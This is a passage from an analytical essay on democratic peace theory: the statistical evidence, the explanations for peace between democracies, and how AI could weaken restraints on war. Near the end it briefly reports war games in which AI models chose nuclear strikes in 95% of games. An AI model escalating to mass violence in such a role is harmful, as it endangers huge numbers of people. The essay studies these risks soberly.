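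Longer samples help but do not settle the matter. Oneal and Russett went back to 1885 and Altman and colleagues to 1900, and both found that more democratic pairs were more peaceful over the whole period. That average could still come mostly from the second half, when there were many more democracies. Imai and Lo's tests of economic confounders use data from 1950 to 1992, almost all of it from the Cold War, so they don't bear on Farber and Gowa's argument. Farber and Gowa found no statistically significant effect before 1914, but there were so few pairs of democracies then that they could easily have missed a real one.

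The years since 1991 offer a better test because the common enemy disappeared, and the Western democracies did not start fighting each other. The hardest case is the 1999 Kargil War between India and Pakistan. Pakistan had an elected government at the time, but its army acted with great independence, so the war looks more like a borderline case than a sign that the democratic peace was collapsing. Still, most Western democracies remained allied with the United States after 1991, so the period does not separate the effects of democracy and alliance as cleanly as Farber and Gowa's critics would like.

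### Lasting differences between pairs

In 2001, Donald Green, Soo Yeon Kim and David Yoon challenged the statistical method itself. They argued that pairs of states differ in lasting ways that no dataset captures, such as their history or the depth of an old grievance, and that ordinary regressions wrongly attribute the effects of these differences to democracy. They instead used a technique called fixed effects, which gives each pair its own baseline risk of conflict, so that each pair is compared only with itself. For example, the method would test whether India and Pakistan had fewer disputes in years when both had elected governments than in years when one did not. With fixed effects, they no longer found that democracy reduced conflict.

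Other specialists objected that the technique discards most of the evidence. The model has to leave out any pair that never has a conflict during the study period, because its outcome never varies. This removed about 90% of pairs, and the removed pairs were more likely to be democratic than those that remained. France and West Germany, for example, were both democracies and stayed at peace from 1950 onwards, so a study that began in 1950 would not count their peace as evidence that democracy prevents conflict. Oneal and Russett also replied that the method distorted the results.

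The objection to fixed effects is convincing, but it does not resolve Green, Kim and Yoon's worry. Their test measures only whether pairs that have fought become more peaceful once both states are democracies. Few pairs have made that change, so the test could easily miss a benefit. Researchers using an ordinary regression can include pairs that never fought, but they may credit democracy with a peace that comes from something lasting about France and Germany or their region. Answering that worry requires a specific candidate for the lasting difference, which critics have looked for in economics and geography.

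### Capitalism

In *The Capitalist Peace* (2007), Erik Gartzke proposed an economic explanation for the peace between democracies. He argued that rich countries gain less from seizing territory, that countries with similar interests have less to fight about, and that open financial markets let governments show their resolve without using force. Threats can scare off investors, so a government that makes them anyway shows its opponent that it is serious. When Gartzke included measures of economic development, financial openness and common interests in his regressions, democracy no longer had a significant effect on disputes.

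Michael Mousseau later proposed a different economic cause. He argued that people who depend on contracts with strangers come to value impartial law, which leads to both democracy and peace. He measured this dependence by how much life insurance people bought. This is a strange measure, because the researchers who had compiled the insurance data found that income, inflation and the development of banks explained purchases better than the rule of law did.

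In *The Democratic Peace*, Dafoe, Oneal and Russett (2013) re-examined these economic challenges with corrected data and 144 alternative versions of the statistical model, and concluded that the peace between democracies was robust. They also disputed that this peace had weakened as democracies became more common. Oneal and Russett were defending their own earlier work, but testing so many versions makes it less likely that they reached their conclusion by picking a convenient model.

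Imai and Lo's calculations also make it hard to explain the whole pattern economically. Financial openness differed between democratic and other pairs by a factor of only about 1.2 or 1.3 under two standard classifications of democracy. National income differed by a factor of four or five but had little connection with disputes. Neither came close to meeting both requirements, except that financial openness met them for disputes in the 1980s under one definition of democracy.

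Trade and democracy may also work together to reduce conflict. *Trade and War, Revisited* (Ito, 2025) found that stronger trade ties went with fewer militarized disputes between democracies, but that the link was weak or almost absent for other pairs of countries. If trade brought peace on its own, it should have a similar effect on autocracies. However, countries may also trade more with partners they already expect to stay at peace with.

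### Settled borders

Douglas Gibler argues that peace between neighbours helps produce democracy, rather than the other way round. Neighbours fight most often over territory. A government that fears losing land keeps a large army, which it can also use against its opponents at home, and frightened citizens are more willing to accept a strong leader. Once neighbours have settled their borders, these pressures ease and democracy becomes more likely. In Gibler's theory, democracies are peaceful neighbours because they resolved their most dangerous disputes before they became democracies. When he controlled for stable borders, whether two neighbours were both democracies no longer made a significant difference to their risk of a dispute.

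The order of events supports him. In one set of pairs, 75% had settled their border at least 35 years before both states were democracies for the first time. But even if settled borders came first, they may not be the whole explanation, because democracy might reduce the remaining risk.

Johann Park and Michael Colaresi re-ran the analysis in 2014 and found that democracy was still associated with peace after they controlled for stable borders. Gibler replied that their result came from states that do not border each other, and that his original finding held for neighbours. The two positions are compatible, since borders could explain most of the peace between neighbours while democracy helps keep the peace between states that do not share a border. Other research suggests that democracy also makes new disputes between neighbours less likely and less severe, but only once they have settled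 their borders.

*An interactive model of democratic peace* found that more democratic neighbours had fewer fatal disputes, but this is evidence against Gibler's theory only to the extent that settled borders don't explain the difference. *A Differentiated View on the Interplay Between Democratic and Territorial Peace Theory* tests his theory more directly, using data on disputes from 1816 to 2001. It reports that pairs of democracies in which civil society can hold governments to account have fewer disputes, even after controlling for border settlement. Checks between branches of government had no separate effect once the model included this kind of accountability.

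Gibler's is the most serious challenge to the claim that democracy causes the peace. It does not weaken as the number of cases grows, as Spiro's does, or depend on one period, as Farber and Gowa's does. Because it explains the correlation, even a perfect record of peace between democracies would not refute it. The same is true of another rival explanation, that a dominant power such as the United States keeps other democracies at peace.

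The tests show a strong correlation between joint democracy and peace, clearest after 1945, but researchers still disagree about its cause. The correlation alone is enough to support premise 3, that democracies rarely fight each other. Premise 4, that the peace will last when democracies have powerful AI, depends on the cause. If settled borders explain most of the peace, AI might leave it largely intact, but if the peace depends on democratic governments needing their citizens to fight wars, AI could weaken it.

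## Why democracies might keep the peace with each other

Normative explanations for the peace between democracies start from the habits and beliefs of people who live in them, while institutional explanations start from elections, parliaments and open debate. A good explanation must also account for the fact that democracies have often fought autocracies. Those wars are hard to explain if democracies are cautious towards everyone. But if they are cautious only towards each other, that caution gives autocracies no reason to feel safe.

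*The Flawed Logic of Democratic Peace Theory* (Rosato, 2003) is the most thorough attack on these explanations. Rosato accepted that democracies rarely fight each other. He broke each explanation into steps, looked for historical evidence that each step happens, and concluded that none reliably does. Several political scientists replied in the same journal in 2005.

### Norms of compromise

According to the normative explanation, politicians in a democracy get used to negotiating and to losing without resorting to violence. They carry these habits into foreign policy and expect politicians from other democracies to do the same. When two democracies disagree, their leaders trust each other not to attack and respect each other's governments as legitimate, so they look for a compromise.

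Owen (1994), in *How Liberalism Produces Democratic Peace*, gave ideas a larger role. He argued that liberals think war is justified only when it protects freedom, so they see no point in fighting a country that is already free. If their government moves towards war with such a country, liberal politicians and newspapers campaign against the war, and even a leader who doesn't share their views has a reason to listen because of elections.

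A democracy and an autocracy lack this trust and respect for each other. Rosato describes two ways this can lead to war. The democracy may attack to free people from a government it considers unjust, or the autocracy may mistake the democracy's willingness to compromise for weakness and keep demanding more until the democracy fights. The normative explanation therefore gives no reason to expect the United States and China to get along better than two autocracies would, and some reason to expect them to get along worse.

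Rosato's main evidence against it is imperialism. Between 1815 and 1975, liberal democracies fought in 66 of the 108 wars that the Correlates of War Project lists between states and peoples outside the state system. Half were conquests of independent peoples and half were fought to keep colonies. Few had anything to do with self-defence or spreading freedom. Britain invaded Afghanistan in 1838 to create a buffer against Russia, though Russia had made no move to occupy the country. France invaded Tunisia in 1881 because it feared that Italy would.

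Kinsella (2005), in *No Rest for the Democratic Peace*, replied that Rosato had missed the dyadic logic of the theory, which concerns how democracies treat each other. Rosato had expected this answer and called it ad hoc. In his view, democracies can trust each other only if they know that democracies fight for liberal reasons alone, and a century of conquest should have destroyed that belief. Kinsella's argument is stronger, since a government can be reliable towards its friends and ruthless towards everyone else. But his defence does not support the hope that a democratic coalition will show restraint towards autocracies (premise 5), because it accepts that democratic norms may not apply to outsiders.

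Some of Rosato's other evidence does concern pairs of democracies. He points to American operations against elected governments during the Cold War. He also cites the political scientist Christopher Layne's study of four crises in which democracies nearly went to war with each other, such as the confrontation between Britain and France at Fashoda in 1898. Layne found that in every case at least one side was prepared to fight, and that calculations of power kept the peace. His sample is small, and he chose the crises because they came close to war, so his study cannot show how often trust prevents a crisis from starting. But it suggests that once a serious crisis begins, trust may do little to prevent war.

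Supporters of the normative explanation often add that democracies trust only countries they *perceive* as democratic. This makes the theory harder to apply. Owen studied ten crises between the United States and another country from 1794 to 1898. Rosato points out that in all but one of them, American politicians disagreed about whether the other country was liberal. The exception was the crisis with Spain that led to war in 1898, when they all thought Spain was illiberal. In five of the nine cases where Owen looked at foreign opinion of the United States, liberals abroad considered it illiberal or were unsure.

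Perceptions can also change to suit policy. Another study that Rosato cites found that American opinion leaders stopped describing Imperial Germany as a democracy as relations with it deteriorated before the First World War. If hostility can change which countries are seen as democracies, then seeing a country as undemocratic may be a result of conflict as well as a cause. A coalition of democracies could have the same problem today, since datasets differ on whether its strongest member is still a democracy.

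### Voters who bear the costs

Kant's argument about consent is the oldest institutional explanation. In modern versions, leaders who want to be re-elected avoid wars that voters would regret. They also have to win over parliament and the public openly, which takes time. This makes democracies slow to mobilize and poor at surprise attacks. When two democracies are in a crisis, both have time to negotiate, and neither has to strike first for fear of being caught unprepared.

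Taken alone, this explanation predicts that mixed pairs, of one democracy and one autocracy, will be safer than pairs of autocracies, because one of the two governments is restrained. Its supporters explain the wars in mixed pairs by adding that autocrats exploit this restraint. An autocrat demands concessions from a democracy that seems reluctant to fight, and eventually the democracy refuses or attacks first.

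Rosato doubts that voters feel the losses from most wars. Outside the two world wars, democracies lost more than 0.1% of their population in only 6% of cases. In 60% of cases they lost less than 0.01%, or fewer than 5,000 people in a country of 50 million. Many modern democracies also have volunteer armies, and volunteers' families may be less likely to protest than conscripts' families.

Nationalism can lead voters to support a war even when they suffer from it. Rosato counts 30 wars since 1815 involving Britain, France, India, Israel or the United States, the most militarily active democracies. They were attacked in 15 of these wars. In 12 of the other 15, the public was enthusiastic about the war or went along with it. The three exceptions were the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956, which he counts separately for each country, and Israel's invasion of Lebanon in 1982. Rosato concedes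 that his list leaves out wars that leaders avoided because they expected voters to object, but he notes that supporters of the theory have not found many such cases.

Rosato also doubts that democracies are slow to mobilize. The United States has used military force abroad more than 200 times, and Congress declared war in only five of those cases. George H. W. Bush wrote of the 1991 Gulf War that "even had Congress not passed the resolution I would have acted". Rosato also lists ten surprise attacks since the start of the Second World War, two of them by democracies (the attack on Egypt in 1956 and Israel's attack in 1967). Democracies made up about a third of states over the period, so he would expect about three if the type of government made no difference. This is weak evidence either way, because chance alone would produce two or fewer democratic attacks about 30% of the time.

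Both attacks were against non-democracies, as were most of the wars that voters supported. The evidence therefore counts heavily against the idea that voters restrain their governments whoever the opponent is, and an autocracy facing a stronger democracy would have to rely on that kind of restraint. It counts less against the idea that voters object to attacking *another democracy*. Rosato answers this second idea mostly by listing crises, including Fashoda, and he had no direct evidence about what voters would support.

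### An experiment on public opinion

Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks collected such evidence for *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (2013). They surveyed about 2,000 people in Britain and the United States, who read about a country that was developing nuclear weapons and would soon have its first bomb. Tomz and Weeks randomly varied whether the country was a democracy. They also described its alliances, trade and military strength, so respondents would not assume a democracy was an ally or a trading partner. They asked whether respondents would support a military strike on the country's nuclear facilities.

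In Britain, 34% of respondents supported a strike when the target country was not a democracy and 21% when it was, a difference of 13 percentage points. In the United States, support fell from 53% to 42%, or 11 points. Because the target's type of government was assigned at random, the difference cannot come from a confounder such as settled borders or the Cold War.

Tomz and Weeks also asked what respondents thought would happen. People considered a democracy with nuclear weapons less threatening and were more likely to think it immoral to attack one. Whether the target was a democracy had little effect on their estimates of a strike's costs or chance of success. This fits the normative explanation better than one in which voters weigh only the costs. The finding also connects the two families of explanation, since norms can affect policy through voters even if leaders do not share them.

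The effect is real but modest. Four in ten Americans still supported bombing a democracy, and a president who wanted to do so could try to persuade others. A hypothetical survey also doesn't measure how far a government would follow public opinion in a real crisis. The result is discouraging for relations between a democracy and an autocracy, because a majority of Americans supported a preventive strike on an autocracy that had not attacked anyone but was about to acquire a powerful weapon.

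### Threats that are costly to abandon

Another institutional explanation concerns information. Governments have reasons to exaggerate how willing they are to fight, so each side in a crisis may think the other is bluffing, and they may end up in a war that both would have preferred to avoid. James Fearon argued in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) that leaders can make a threat more believable if backing down would lose them support at home. This loss of support is called an *audience cost*, and Fearon suggested that it could be larger for democratic leaders because voters can remove them.

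Suppose a leader considers war 10 points worse than quietly giving way. Without an audience cost, a threat to fight would be a bluff. But if backing down after a public threat is 20 points worse than quietly giving way, a leader who has made a threat would rather fight than back down. A leader who considers war 40 points worse than quietly giving way would still back down, and so has a reason not to threaten at all. An opponent who sees a threat can therefore infer that the leader who made it is more likely to fight. However, if both leaders make public threats before either understands the other's position, both may end up preferring war to backing down.

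A 1998 article by Kenneth Schultz added the role of opposition parties to this explanation. An opposition party can gain from exposing a bluff or opposing an unpopular war, so when it supports the government's threat, a foreign government has better reason to believe the threat. In a crisis between two democracies, each side can judge the other's threats this way. When a democracy faces an autocracy, only the autocracy has this advantage, and the democracy may struggle to tell whether the autocracy is bluffing. The explanation therefore predicts more wars by mistake in mixed pairs than between two democracies, though perhaps fewer than between two governments that are both hard to read. Some autocrats may also face audience costs, meaning punishment at home for backing down from a threat.

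Rosato objects that openness can produce more noise than information. In 1967, for example, Egypt's president, Nasser, could find support in Israel's noisy domestic politics for whatever he already believed about Israel's intentions. Opposition parties also tend to support the government in a crisis. By Schultz's own count, they supported 84% of the deterrent threats that democratic governments made, so Rosato thinks their support reveals very little.

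An opposition party's support for a threat may reveal little even if its dissent reveals a lot. If half of all threats are serious, and oppositions support 95% of the serious ones and 73% of the bluffs, they support 84% overall. Support would then raise the probability that a threat is serious only from 50% to 57%, but dissent would lower it to 16%. Governments that expect dissent may also not make the threat, which would help explain why support is so common. Rosato replies that governments sometimes fight despite dissent, as the United States did in Korea. This shows that dissent can mislead foreign governments, but not that they should ignore it.

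Slantchev, Alexandrova and Gartzke (2005), in *Probabilistic Causality, Selection Bias, and the Logic of the Democratic Peace*, argue that the 1967 case supports the theory. If clear signals prevent wars, the crises that end in war will tend to be the ones where the signals failed. They are right that the case does not refute the theory, but it is only weak evidence for the theory. Nasser would have been just as confused if democratic signals almost never worked. Only a comparison with crises that ended peacefully could show how often such signals work.

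### The selectorate model

In *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) proposed an explanation that does not depend on leaders holding peaceful norms or voters disliking war. They wanted to account for eight patterns at once, including democracies' wars against autocracies. According to *Selectorate theory*, a set of course notes on their paper, they thought the normative explanation could not account for colonial conquest and that earlier institutional explanations mostly just asserted that democratic leaders were more constrained.

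Selectorate theory assumes that every leader wants to stay in office, which requires the support of a *winning coalition* from within the *selectorate*, meaning everyone with a say in choosing the leader. A dictator may need a thousand generals, officials and relatives, while an elected leader may need tens of millions of voters. Leaders can offer supporters private rewards, such as money and jobs, or policies that benefit everyone, such as security.

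A leader with $1 billion to hand out can give 1,000 supporters $1 million each or 50 million supporters $20 each. Hardly anyone would stay loyal to a failing government for $20, so a leader who needs that many supporters has to compete on policy, and losing a war is a very visible policy failure.

This affects how hard leaders try once a war has begun. Suppose that spending another $100 million on the war would raise the chance of winning by ten percentage points, and that victory is worth $1,000 to each citizen. The spending then gives each supporter an expected benefit of $100. It also takes away $100,000 of each supporter's private rewards if there are 1,000 of them, but only $2 if there are 50 million. In general, the extra effort is worthwhile for supporters when:

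number of supporters × increase in the chance of victory × value of victory to each > cost of the extra effort

With these figures, putting the money into the war becomes worthwhile at one million supporters. A democratic leader does so, while a dictator keeps the money for the generals.

Supporters of a dictator are also more willing to forgive defeat. *Policy Failure and Political Survival* describes a "norm of loyalty" that grows with the size of the selectorate, because supporters fear being left out of the next coalition. If a dictator needs 1,000 supporters from a selectorate of ten million, a general who joins a challenger may have only a one in 10,000 chance of keeping a place in the new ruling group. In a democracy where a leader needs the support of 50 million out of 100 million voters, a voter who switches has an even chance of being in the next coalition. The general risks much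 more by switching sides, so a dictator can often stay in power after losing a war.

Democratic leaders therefore prefer to fight only wars they are very likely to win. Suppose each of two democratic leaders requires an 80% chance of victory. The two chances cannot add up to more than 100%, so at most one leader can be willing to fight. If the countries are evenly matched, both leaders would rather negotiate, especially since each knows the other country would fight as hard as it could. If one country has a 90% chance of winning, the other's leader will usually prefer to make concessions.

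When a democracy faces an autocracy, the autocrat may fight against poor odds because he is less likely to lose his position if defeated. A democracy that is confident of winning has little reason to hold back, so the model predicts that democracies will readily fight weak opponents. This prediction fits their colonial wars better than the normative explanation does. A large lead in AI could therefore make a democracy less cautious, by turning strong opponents into weak ones. Among democracies, the same lead would remove the balance that makes both sides negotiate, and peace would then depend on the weaker ones giving way.

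Wikisum, a collection of student notes, objects that the model does not explain why the United States does not invade Canada. The American leader would be nearly certain to win, and a Canadian leader who expected to lose would have to offer concessions. The United States does not routinely demand concessions under threat of invasion, so something besides the fear of losing must keep the peace.

Fearon's *A Simple Political Economy of Relations among Democracies and Autocracies* (2013) offers one possible explanation, based on what each side could gain from conquest. An autocrat who conquers a country gets new subjects to tax. Citizens of a full democracy gain little from conquering another one, because they have to share the proceeds among many people and give the conquered people a say. A "colonialist" democracy, which rules conquered people without giving them the vote, has more to gain,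 and in Fearon's model such democracies are more likely to fight each other than full democracies are. This would explain why Canada is safe from the United States, but only if Americans are unable or unwilling to exploit foreigners without making them citizens.

Arena and Nicoletti rebuilt simple versions of the selectorate model from its core assumptions and found that these do not clearly predict a democratic peace. The prediction depends on additional modelling choices that they consider hard to justify. They also found that leaders with large coalitions might rely on benefits that go to their own supporters as a group rather than to everyone. The dollar example shows why private rewards become a poor way to keep a large coalition, but it does not prove that the leader will spend the money on the common good or that two such leaders will avoid war.

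### Do democratic leaders pay for losing?

The selectorate model and Kant's argument both assume that failure in war is especially dangerous for democratic leaders. Rosato tested this with data on what happened to leaders after wars. He counted a war as high-casualty if it killed at least one person in 2,000, and he left out leaders removed or punished by foreign powers.

| | Number of cases | Leader lost office | Leader exiled, imprisoned or killed |
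|---|---|---|---|
| Democracies that lost | 4 | 3 (75%) | 0 (0%) |
| Autocracies that lost | 89 | 31 (35%) | 26 (29%) |
| Democracies in costly wars | 15 | 4 (27%) | 1 (7%) |
| Autocracies in costly wars | 77 | 27 (35%) | 21 (27%) |

Democratic leaders who lost a war were twice as likely to lose office as autocrats who did, but there were only four such democrats. One was the Australian prime minister Robert Menzies, who retired in his seventies, years before the defeat in Vietnam. Autocrats who lost faced exile, prison or death much more often. Rosato concludes that democratic leaders have no more reason to fear a failed war than dictators have.

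Slantchev and colleagues answer that leaders choose their wars with the consequences in mind. If defeat ends democratic leaders' careers, they will fight only when they expect to win, so very few should lose wars, and most of those who do should lose office. Slantchev and colleagues consider the table overwhelming support for this idea.

That is too strong, because even if losing democrats were no more likely than losing autocrats to lose office, there would still be about a 14% chance that at least three of the four losing democrats would. The small number of democratic defeats is better evidence. Rosato reports that 34% of democratic cases and 42% of autocratic ones were costly, which implies about 44 cases for democracies and 183 for autocracies. Democracies therefore lost in about 9% of their cases and autocracies in nearly half of theirs.

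Democracies could also win more often because they are richer or have stronger allies. Desch argues in *Democracy and Victory* (2002) that the conditions that make a country democratic may also help it win, and that regime type hardly matters. If democratic leaders chose their wars carefully, they should also have avoided wars with heavy losses, but they did so only slightly more often than autocrats. The data are compatible with careful selection of wars, but they don't show whether democracies win because of it or because they are stronger.

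### How much each mechanism has to explain

The broadest disagreement is about what counts as evidence against an explanation. Slantchev and colleagues accuse Rosato of treating each mechanism as a guarantee and rejecting it after a few failures, when most of the theories claim only that democracy makes peace more likely. In their example, democracies send a clear signal in only 50 of 500 crises, but the signals still have value in those 50. Slantchev and colleagues concede that many of the theories may be inconsistent or ad hoc. Gartzke, one of the three, soon proposed his own economic explanation instead.

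A mechanism that halves the risk of war still leaves half of the wars, so a historian can find many failures even if the mechanism is real. But a weak tendency cannot explain a strong pattern by itself. If five independent mechanisms contributed equally, each would have to reduce the risk of war by about 54% to produce Imai and Lo's 47-fold difference. For the much smaller difference in militarized disputes, a reduction of 14% to 17% each would be enough. Several modest mechanisms could plausibly explain why democracies have fewer disputes with each other, but the near absence of wars between them requires stronger mechanisms or an additional cause other than democracy.

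Rosato suspects that this other factor is American power. In *Explaining the Democratic Peace* (2005), he maintained that none of his critics had cast serious doubt on his argument. He showed that no mechanism is reliable enough to guarantee peace, but he did not show that the mechanisms have no effect. The experiment by Tomz and Weeks is good evidence that at least one of them has some effect.

Premise 4, that the peace will survive powerful AI, depends partly on whether the peace rests mainly on one mechanism or on several. If AI removed one of five equal mechanisms, other pairs of countries would still fight about 22 times as often as pairs of democracies. If the peace depended mainly on a single mechanism and AI removed it, most of the difference would disappear.

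## What AI does to the restraints on democratic war-making

Several mechanisms that might keep democracies at peace depend on conditions that AI could change. Voters have reason to be cautious when their own soldiers may die, leaders need thousands of people to carry out a war, public debate takes time, and citizens can see much of what their government does. Most of the evidence on how technology affects these restraints comes from drones, which keep pilots out of danger but still take many people to run. Claims about more capable AI are largely projections.

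### Why democracies want unmanned weapons

Kant expected citizens who bear the burdens of war to be "very cautious" about starting one. Sauer and Schörnig (2012) point out in *Killer drones* that cautious people still weigh what they could lose against what they could gain, so they may choose war once they have less to lose. They argue that the interests and norms that supposedly make democracies peaceful also attract them to unmanned weapons. Voters dislike military spending, and drones look cheaper than crewed aircraft. Voters also dislike losing soldiers, especially in wars that aren't necessary for national survival, and drones carry no crew. Liberal norms require care for civilians, and a drone can circle for hours until it has a clear shot.

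In 2011, 24 of the 34 countries listed as holding medium or heavy drones were democracies by their Polity scores. Rich countries can afford more drones and are more often democracies, so the figure does not show that democracy itself creates the demand. Sauer and Schörnig reply that even rich countries have to choose what to buy. The US Army, for example, gave up a fast, stealthy helicopter in 2004 for slower drones that were easier to detect.

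Sauer and Schörnig expect drones, an apparent "silver bullet" for democracies, to backfire. Autocracies can copy the technology cheaply once democracies have paid to develop it, and China was already displaying about 25 drone models by 2010. Enemies who cannot reach soldiers may attack civilians instead. Most importantly, leaders may approve missions they would have rejected if their own troops had been at risk. Sauer and Schörnig conclude that democracies will become more prone to war against non-democracies.

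Sauer and Schörnig's main example is the 2011 intervention in Libya. American law generally requires a president to end military action after 60 days unless Congress approves it. The Obama administration argued that it did not need approval because the operation was limited, used no ground troops and put no Americans at risk. The example shows that low risk can weaken a legal restraint as well as a political one. But crewed aircraft also bombed Libya, so the United States might well have intervened without drones. Sauer and Schörnig did not test whether countries with drones fight more often than similar countries without them.

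### Experiments on public support

Two incidents over Bosnia in 1995 suggest that the public may react less strongly to the loss of a drone than to the downing of a pilot. After the American pilot Scott O'Grady was shot down, his six days in hiding and his rescue became a major news story. The loss of a Predator drone later that summer attracted much less attention.

Walsh and Schulzke (2018), who describe both incidents in *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, tested whether drones make Americans more willing to launch attacks. They gave people a mock news story about an American plan to attack al-Qaeda bases in Yemen. The story randomly varied whether the attack would use drones, crewed aircraft or paratroopers, and respondents rated their support on a seven-point scale. The respondents were a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults and another 1,202 people from an online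 labour market.

In the representative sample, the odds that a respondent gave the plan the fullest support were 28% lower if it used paratroopers instead of drones, after controls for age, party and other characteristics. If 40% of people fully supported a drone strike, about 32% would fully support sending paratroopers. In the online sample, the odds were 35% to 37% lower. Respondents expected many more American casualties from a ground attack, but they thought all three plans were about equally likely to succeed and to kill civilians. This fits the idea that the risk to soldiers explains the difference in support, although respondents had read in the drone story that no American personnel would be at risk.

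Walsh and Schulzke consider the effect modest, and they found no significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. The public seems to regard any air attack on an enemy with weak air defences as fairly safe, so ordinary air power may already have removed much of this restraint. AI could remove more of it if robots took over work that now needs ground troops, such as holding a city, but surveys about drone strikes can't measure that.

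A later study, *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (McDonald and Walsh, 2020), casts doubt on even the modest effect. Leaders may choose drones when a target is especially dangerous for soldiers, so people who read about drones and people who read about paratroopers may imagine different missions. In three new experiments, McDonald and Walsh told respondents that the weather had determined the choice, and support for drone strikes and ground attacks no longer differed. But *Prone to Drone*, a dissertation also based on a series of experiments, found that people saw drones as less risky and were therefore more willing to support force. The evidence so far suggests that drones raise public support for force a little or not at all.

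The purpose of the attack may matter too. Walsh and Schulzke found that drone attacks had more public support than other kinds of attack for every goal they tested, including changing a foreign government, but the advantage tended to be smallest when the goal was fighting terrorists. Experiments about terrorists may therefore understate how much drones help a leader win support for other wars.

Many people are uneasy about weapons that choose their own targets, and this unease could be a restraint. *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a 2023 survey experiment in the United States, found that attitudes depended significantly on how error-prone people thought these weapons were compared with human-operated ones. The unease may therefore fade if the weapons become more reliable. These results may not hold in other countries, and *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* (2026) warns that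 the "terrorist" targets common in such experiments may inflate approval.

If AI lets democracies fight with fewer losses, their restraint towards autocracies should weaken more than their restraint towards each other. Tomz and Weeks found that reluctance to bomb a democracy came mainly from beliefs about threat and morality, which would not change if soldiers were out of danger. This gives some support to premise 4, that the peace between democracies will survive powerful AI, but it does not support premise 6, that democracies will hold back from attacking autocracies even when they can win with few losses.

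Leaders may respond to drones more strongly than voters do. In *The Remote Revolution*, Lin-Greenberg (2025) uses wargames, survey experiments and historical cases to argue that drones lead governments to use force more often, but that these operations are less likely to escalate than similar ones with crewed aircraft. The Bosnian incidents suggest one reason, since a lost drone leaves no dead or captured pilot for the public to worry about. Drones might therefore increase the number of militarized disputes that researchers count, but not the number of wars. Lin-Greenberg's evidence concerns limited operations and may not apply to a country that uses a large AI lead to try to disarm a rival.

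### Fewer people to say no

Amodei worries that AI will leave too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful of people could operate an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. Today's unmanned weapons still need far more people than that. According to a 2011 estimate that Sauer and Schörnig cite, a single Predator or Reaper needed as many as 170 people to launch, control and repair it and to study its images. But they also describe operators moving from flying one drone to supervising several, and more capable AI could take over much of the remaining work.

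It is hard to say how often the need for cooperation from soldiers and officials has prevented a foreign war. Democracies fought dozens of colonial wars with human soldiers, so soldiers' refusals to fight cannot have been a dependable check. Officials who object, resign or leak plans may matter more, and a government that replaced them with AI would lose the warnings they give.

AI companies can also refuse to cooperate, but they have become less inclined to. *Computer says, "war"* (Erskine and Miller, 2026) describes agreements in late 2024 by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to make their models available for American defence and security work. In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons. Anthropic's agreement gives Amodei a commercial interest in the military use of AI, although his warning about concentrated control goes against that interest.

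Amodei's remedy is closer oversight, possibly from outside the executive, but he does not specify who would have to approve an attack or how quickly. A legislature could demand a vote before any offensive use, but a president may argue that the rule does not apply, as one did over Libya. Oversight is also better suited to preventing a coup than a foreign war, because legislators have good reason to stop a president from turning drones on them but may gladly approve an attack on an unpopular autocracy.

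### Less time to decide

Democracies' slow debates are supposed to give both sides in a crisis time to negotiate. Sauer and Schörnig expect automation to create pressure for more automation, because waiting for a human decision becomes a disadvantage when the enemy's machines act immediately. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) warns that the speed of AI-enabled operations is reducing human judgment to a marginal role. Both sources forecast how wars might escalate, but neither measures how AI has changed governments' decisions to start them.

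Erskine and Miller distinguish two ways AI could influence the decision to go to war. An automated defence system might respond to a cyberattack or to another country's underwater drone, and so begin a conflict that no leader chose. Or AI might advise leaders who still make the final decision. The danger then is *automation bias*, people's tendency to trust and follow a computer's output. Better AI could make this bias worse, because officials who overruled it would more often turn out to be wrong. Companies have reportedly already tested systems that predict acts of aggression by adversaries.

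*Promise or Peril?* (McCauley 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, also studies AI advice. McCauley argues that such advice could fundamentally change leaders' calculations about violence and lower the barriers to war, with serious risks of escalation. This is also a judgment about where current practice may lead.

Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three widely used AI models play war games against each other, and they used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, according to *AI Opted to Use Nuclear Weapons 95% of the Time* (Common Dreams, 2026). Newer models have since replaced the ones he tested. *When the world's at stake* (War on the Rocks, 2026) objects that the result offers little insight into nuclear conflicts that humans control. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (AI Frontiers) considers it unlikely that any government would hand AI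 the decision to launch, but expects AI to increase the risk of war through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines, even with humans in charge.

The speed of weapons matters most when a government believes it is under attack, because a government planning a war of choice can debate for months however fast its weapons are. But fast weapons could also end a war before opposition has time to form. If a democracy with a large lead could win in days, a law that lets the president fight for 60 days without legislative approval would not restrain it.

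### What the public can see

Voters can punish a reckless war only if they know about it. The American drone strikes in Pakistan that Walsh and Schulzke describe show how hard it can be for voters to find out. Pakistan's government initially claimed responsibility for the first strike, in 2004. Strikes rose from at most four a year before 2008 to about 122 in 2010, and estimates of the total killed range from 2,476 to 3,989. Outside scrutiny still had some effect. As criticism of civilian deaths grew in Pakistan, the United States tightened its rules, and strikes fell to 48 in 2012.

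Poor visibility also weakens the mechanisms that depend on information. An opposition party cannot expose a bluff it has not heard about, and a leader faces no audience costs for abandoning a secret threat. AI could worsen this problem by making covert operations easier, or reduce it by helping journalists search satellite images and official records. No one has yet reliably measured which effect is larger.

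These checks on presidents were weakening before AI became an important weapon. Potter's *Four Trends That Could Put the Democratic Peace at Risk* noted that, about two years into the American campaign against Islamic State, Congress had still not voted for or against it. It also noted that most American international agreements, including the nuclear deal with Iran, were now executive agreements, which don't need the Senate approval that a treaty does. Most voters were already removed from the fighting because it was done by volunteer soldiers, private contractors and special forces.

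Potter argues that democracies behave differently in conflicts because oppositions and informed citizens can limit their leaders, and that some autocracies with strong institutions behave similarly. If he is right, a country could keep holding free elections, and so remain a democracy in most datasets, while losing much of what made it cautious. His examples show that presidents have more freedom to act, but he does not show that this has led to more wars.

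### How AI could make war less likely

AI could also prevent some wars by giving governments a more accurate idea of who would win. Walsh and Schulzke describe a standard model in which two countries can avoid war if there is a settlement that both prefer to fighting. Such a settlement exists when:

cost of war to both sides ≥ value of what they are disputing × disagreement about the first side's chance of winning

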